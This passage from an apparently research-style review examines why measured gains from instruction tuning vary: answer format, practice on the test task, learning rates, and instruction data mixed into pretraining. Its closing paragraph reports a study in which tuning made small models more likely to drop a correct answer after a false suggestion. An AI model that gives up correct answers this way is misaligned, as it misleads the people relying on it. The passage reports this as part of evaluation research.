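Switching from cloze to letter answers barely changed the 7B model's score but raised Llama 2 13B's considerably. Llama 3 8B, which had far more pretraining than either, benefited most. It scores about the same as Llama 2 13B with cloze answers and 11 points higher with letters. The measured gain from tuning could therefore differ greatly depending on which format was used for the base score.

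Choosing an answer by its letter seems to be partly a separate skill. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) looked at models' internal activity when the prompt labelled the answers with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. Some models at first favoured A, B, C or D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in their late layers.

Small models take a long time to learn to answer by letter. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5B model, cites a SmolLM2 finding that MMLU scores by letter rose above chance only after 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. Cloze scores level off much earlier. For this reason, *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), which tracked a 1.6B model in both formats, recommends cloze for measuring progress during pretraining.

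The Gamayun report also compares base and tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on MMLU questions answered by letter. Tuning considerably helped Gemma 3 1B, which was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.2 1B, which was pretrained on 9 trillion. Models pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens gained little or nothing. Models of similar size can therefore gain a lot from tuning or nothing, depending on whether they learned the letter format beforehand.

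Gamayun was pretrained on only 2.6 trillion tokens, so its developers made about 380,000 multiple-choice questions for the tuning data. They based the questions on documents already in the pretraining data, so the questions gave the model practice in the format without adding much new knowledge.

### Practice on the kind of test used

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this kind of practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from training on the test's own questions, and they consider it legitimate. But it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more practice than others.

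In a test of 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same amount of pretraining compute.

They correct for this by tuning every model on the same examples before each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead then fell to about half a point on both tests. The tuning had helped the older models much more, many of which had scored at chance beforehand.

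The answer format also changed the measured gap between newer and older models. With cloze scoring, they differed by about a point or less on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When models answered the same questions by letter, the newer ones led by 7 to 12 points. If the newer models had simply memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats.

Practice also changes how scores appear to depend on size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe accuracy $A$ with a curve that stays at the level of guessing, $r$, until pretraining compute $C$ passes a take-off point, and then rises in a straight line. Leaving out the term for newer models, it is

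$$A = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c)$$

where $c$ is the logarithm of the compute at take-off. They fitted the curve to the older models' MMLU scores after different amounts of practice. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in scores that a plain straight line with no take-off point explains.

| Practice examples | Compute at take-off (operations) | Explained by a straight line |
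|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 63% |
| 6,400 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 80% |
| 16,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 91% |
| 64,000 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 95% |

Without training on practice examples, the ability to answer MMLU questions seems to appear suddenly at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 examples, it appears at about the scale of Pythia 410M, and scores rise much more smoothly with compute.

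The formula also shows how practice alone could produce a gain that grows with size. Suppose tuning lowers the take-off point from $c$ to $c'$ and leaves the slope $\alpha$ unchanged. The gain is then

$$G = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \log C \le c' \\ \alpha(\log C - c') & \text{if } c' < \log C < c \\ \alpha(c - c') & \text{if } \log C \ge c \end{cases}$$

The smallest models gain nothing, the gain grows with size among medium models, and all models above the old take-off point gain the same amount. A researcher who tested only small and medium models would find that larger models benefit more, even if tuning had taught them only how to take the test.

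The take-off point without practice falls between the sizes that lost and gained in both early reports. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, FLAN's 8B model used about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations and the 68B model $1.2 \times 10^{23}$. Anthropic's 2.7B and 13B models used about $6 \times 10^{21}$ and $3 \times 10^{22}$. (These estimates are not in the papers.)

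This is only weak evidence that learning to take tests caused the change, because both gaps are wide. Learning to take tests also doesn't explain why FLAN's 8B model got worse. FLAN's tuning prompts listed the possible answers wherever a task had a fixed set, so the 8B model had plenty of practice with listed answers and should have improved if this explanation were right. The difference in prompts between the base and tuned models might still explain some of its loss.

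### Equal practice for very small models

The same correction can be used to compare a base model with its own tuned version, by giving both the same practice before testing them. *CLASS-IT* (Capone, Bondielli and Lenci, 2025) did this with two very small models, of 100M and 140M parameters, pretrained on about 91 million words, roughly what a 10-year-old has heard or read. The instruction data were telephone conversations and questions about Simple Wikipedia articles.

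When the researchers further tuned the base and instruction-tuned models on standard language tasks, with up to 10,000 examples per task, the instruction-tuned models did slightly better. On every task at least one of them beat the base model, but this is weak evidence because each base model had five tuned versions. Even if instruction tuning had no effect, the best of the six would be a tuned one five times out of six. Better evidence is that the only two models to do better than average on every task were both 140M models tuned on one of the datasets and then the other.

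In zero-shot tests, instruction tuning brought no clear gain. These tests compare the probabilities of words or sentences, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, so the model doesn't have to write an answer and can't gain from learning a format. Capone and colleagues suggest that tuning may have narrowed such small models towards conversation and factual questions at the expense of general language ability. They cite earlier work that didn't find this problem in larger models, but they didn't test any larger models themselves.

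### One learning rate can help on some tests and hurt on others

Training settings can change the measured gain as much as the test can. The most important settings are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each parameter update.

In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) tuned a 1.7B model on the Tülu 3 instruction data twice, once with a learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 8, and once with a learning rate of $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 32. Both runs started from the same base model, so the difference between their scores equals the difference between their gains.

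| Test | High rate, small batch | Low rate, large batch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 61.0 | 47.8 | +13.2 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 42.8 | +6.2 |
| BBH | 34.7 | 34.0 | +0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.6 | 17.9 | −0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 72.7 | 76.9 | −4.2 |
| ARC | 51.0 | 55.6 | −4.6 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 67.5 | −6.0 |

The two settings' average scores differ by less than a point, but their scores on individual tests differ by up to 13 points. A study that tested only instruction following and arithmetic would find the first setting much better, and one that tested only ARC and HellaSwag would find the opposite.

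Alrashed argues that small models need a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size than large ones. In Tülu 3, the ratio was $0.039 \times 10^{-6}$ at 8B and $0.016 \times 10^{-6}$ at 70B. The two SmolTulu runs used $11.25 \times 10^{-6}$ and $0.097 \times 10^{-6}$. The developers chose these ratios, so they don't show which ratio is best at each size. The best ratio also varied by test. In a wider search with a 135M model, IFEval scores were highest at low ratios, the reverse of the result at 1.7B.

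The two SmolTulu runs also can't separate the effect of learning rate from that of batch size. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* points out that researchers often lower the learning rate for small batches but leave the optimiser's other settings unchanged, although those may need adjusting too.

### Does the best learning rate depend on size?

A more systematic search found little change with size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6B to 32B parameters on four datasets from customers' tasks. Each run used 5,000 examples once. For adapters, the best learning rate was about $10^{-3}$ at every size. For full tuning it was about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and they fitted a rule of the form

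$$\text{best rate} \propto h^{-p}$$

where $h$ is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. For the Qwen models, the estimate of $p$ was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.75. The 32B Qwen3 is 2.5 times as wide as the 1.7B, so its best rate would be about 22% lower, or at most half as high. SmolTulu's higher learning rate was 18 times that of the 8B Tülu 3 model.

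The two results may be compatible because they come from different measures. O'Neill and colleagues chose the best rate by the loss on new examples of the training task, while Alrashed used benchmarks that cover other abilities. A rate that suits the training task may still damage those other abilities. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024) tuned a 7B model at several rates from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$. The lowest rate gave the best results on most benchmarks, and scores fell as the rate rose. The paper suggests that smaller changes to the parameters preserve more of what the model learned earlier.

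The gain is the share of newly right answers minus the share of forgotten ones. A learning rate that is far too low keeps both near zero, so it produces a small gain rather than a loss. A rate that is too high can cause a lot of forgetting. Suppose a small and a large model are tuned at the same rate and each gets 6 points of newly right answers, but the small model forgets 9 points and the large one forgets 2. The small model loses 3 points overall and the large one gains 4. At a lower rate, the small model might get 4 points of newly right answers and forget 1, for a gain of 3. Someone who tried only the first rate could wrongly conclude that small models can't benefit from tuning, when that rate was just too high for the small model.

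O'Neill and colleagues found a training setting that failed at one model size, here the larger one. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-3}$, three times the best rate for adapters, most runs still improved on the untuned model. But the 8B model, the largest Llama they tested, failed to improve in any of its 16 runs at this rate, across all four datasets and four batch sizes. Larger models generally became unstable first.

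This makes FLAN's learning rate a less likely explanation for its result. Wei and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for every size, close to the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found for full tuning of models from 0.6B to 32B parameters. The models and the amount of training differ, so the match isn't conclusive. But a rate too high for the large models would have produced the opposite of FLAN's pattern. The rate could have caused the small models' losses only if it damaged their other abilities while still letting them learn the tuning tasks, which is possible but untested.

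### Instruction data before tuning begins

Developers of base models also increasingly include instructions or question-and-answer text in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP Neo among the models with instruction data in pretraining, and report that StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. Gamayun's developers added instruction data to a late stage of pretraining on 400 billion tokens and found it helpful.

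Moving some of the instruction data into pretraining can shrink the measured gain even if the finished model is just as good. Suppose a base model scores 35 and its tuned version 60, a gain of 25 points. After the move, the base model might score 50 and the tuned version still 60, a gain of only 10 points.

The comparison of model families by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Before any practice, the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in pretraining, looked clearly better than Pythia and Llama 2. After the same practice, all three families scored similarly at the same pretraining compute. The Pythia models gained far more, mostly because Qwen 1.5 had already had such practice during pretraining.

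A trend with model size can arise in the same way if a developer gives small models a larger share of instruction data than large ones, or trains them for longer relative to their size. Measuring the gain from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any instruction data would avoid the problem, but developers don't always release one.

### A gain in format is still useful

A gain from learning a format can still be useful. A program can't use a tool call in the wrong format, and a person asking a question gets little from a model that ranks the right answer highest but writes something else. A plain comparison that tests each version the way people will use it is the relevant one for choosing a model. Giving the versions equal practice or using a cloze test is better for finding out whether tuning improved the model's knowledge or reasoning.

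Tuning can also change results among models that can already use the required format. According to Wang, He and colleagues, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share a base model and differ only in later training. On ContractBench, GPT-5 scored 70.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 48.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 74.7%. All three can make tool calls, and many of GPT-5.1's failures came from sending a wrong or altered value.

Some losses are hard to explain by answer format. Plain RLHF lowered InstructGPT's HellaSwag scores at all three sizes, with and without examples in the prompt, whereas the 14B Qwen3's loss on Math-500 nearly disappeared when a second program graded the answers. In De Marez and colleagues' study of false suggestions, tuning made several small models more likely to abandon a correct answer. The study only compared the probabilities of two options, so badly formatted answers can't explain that result.
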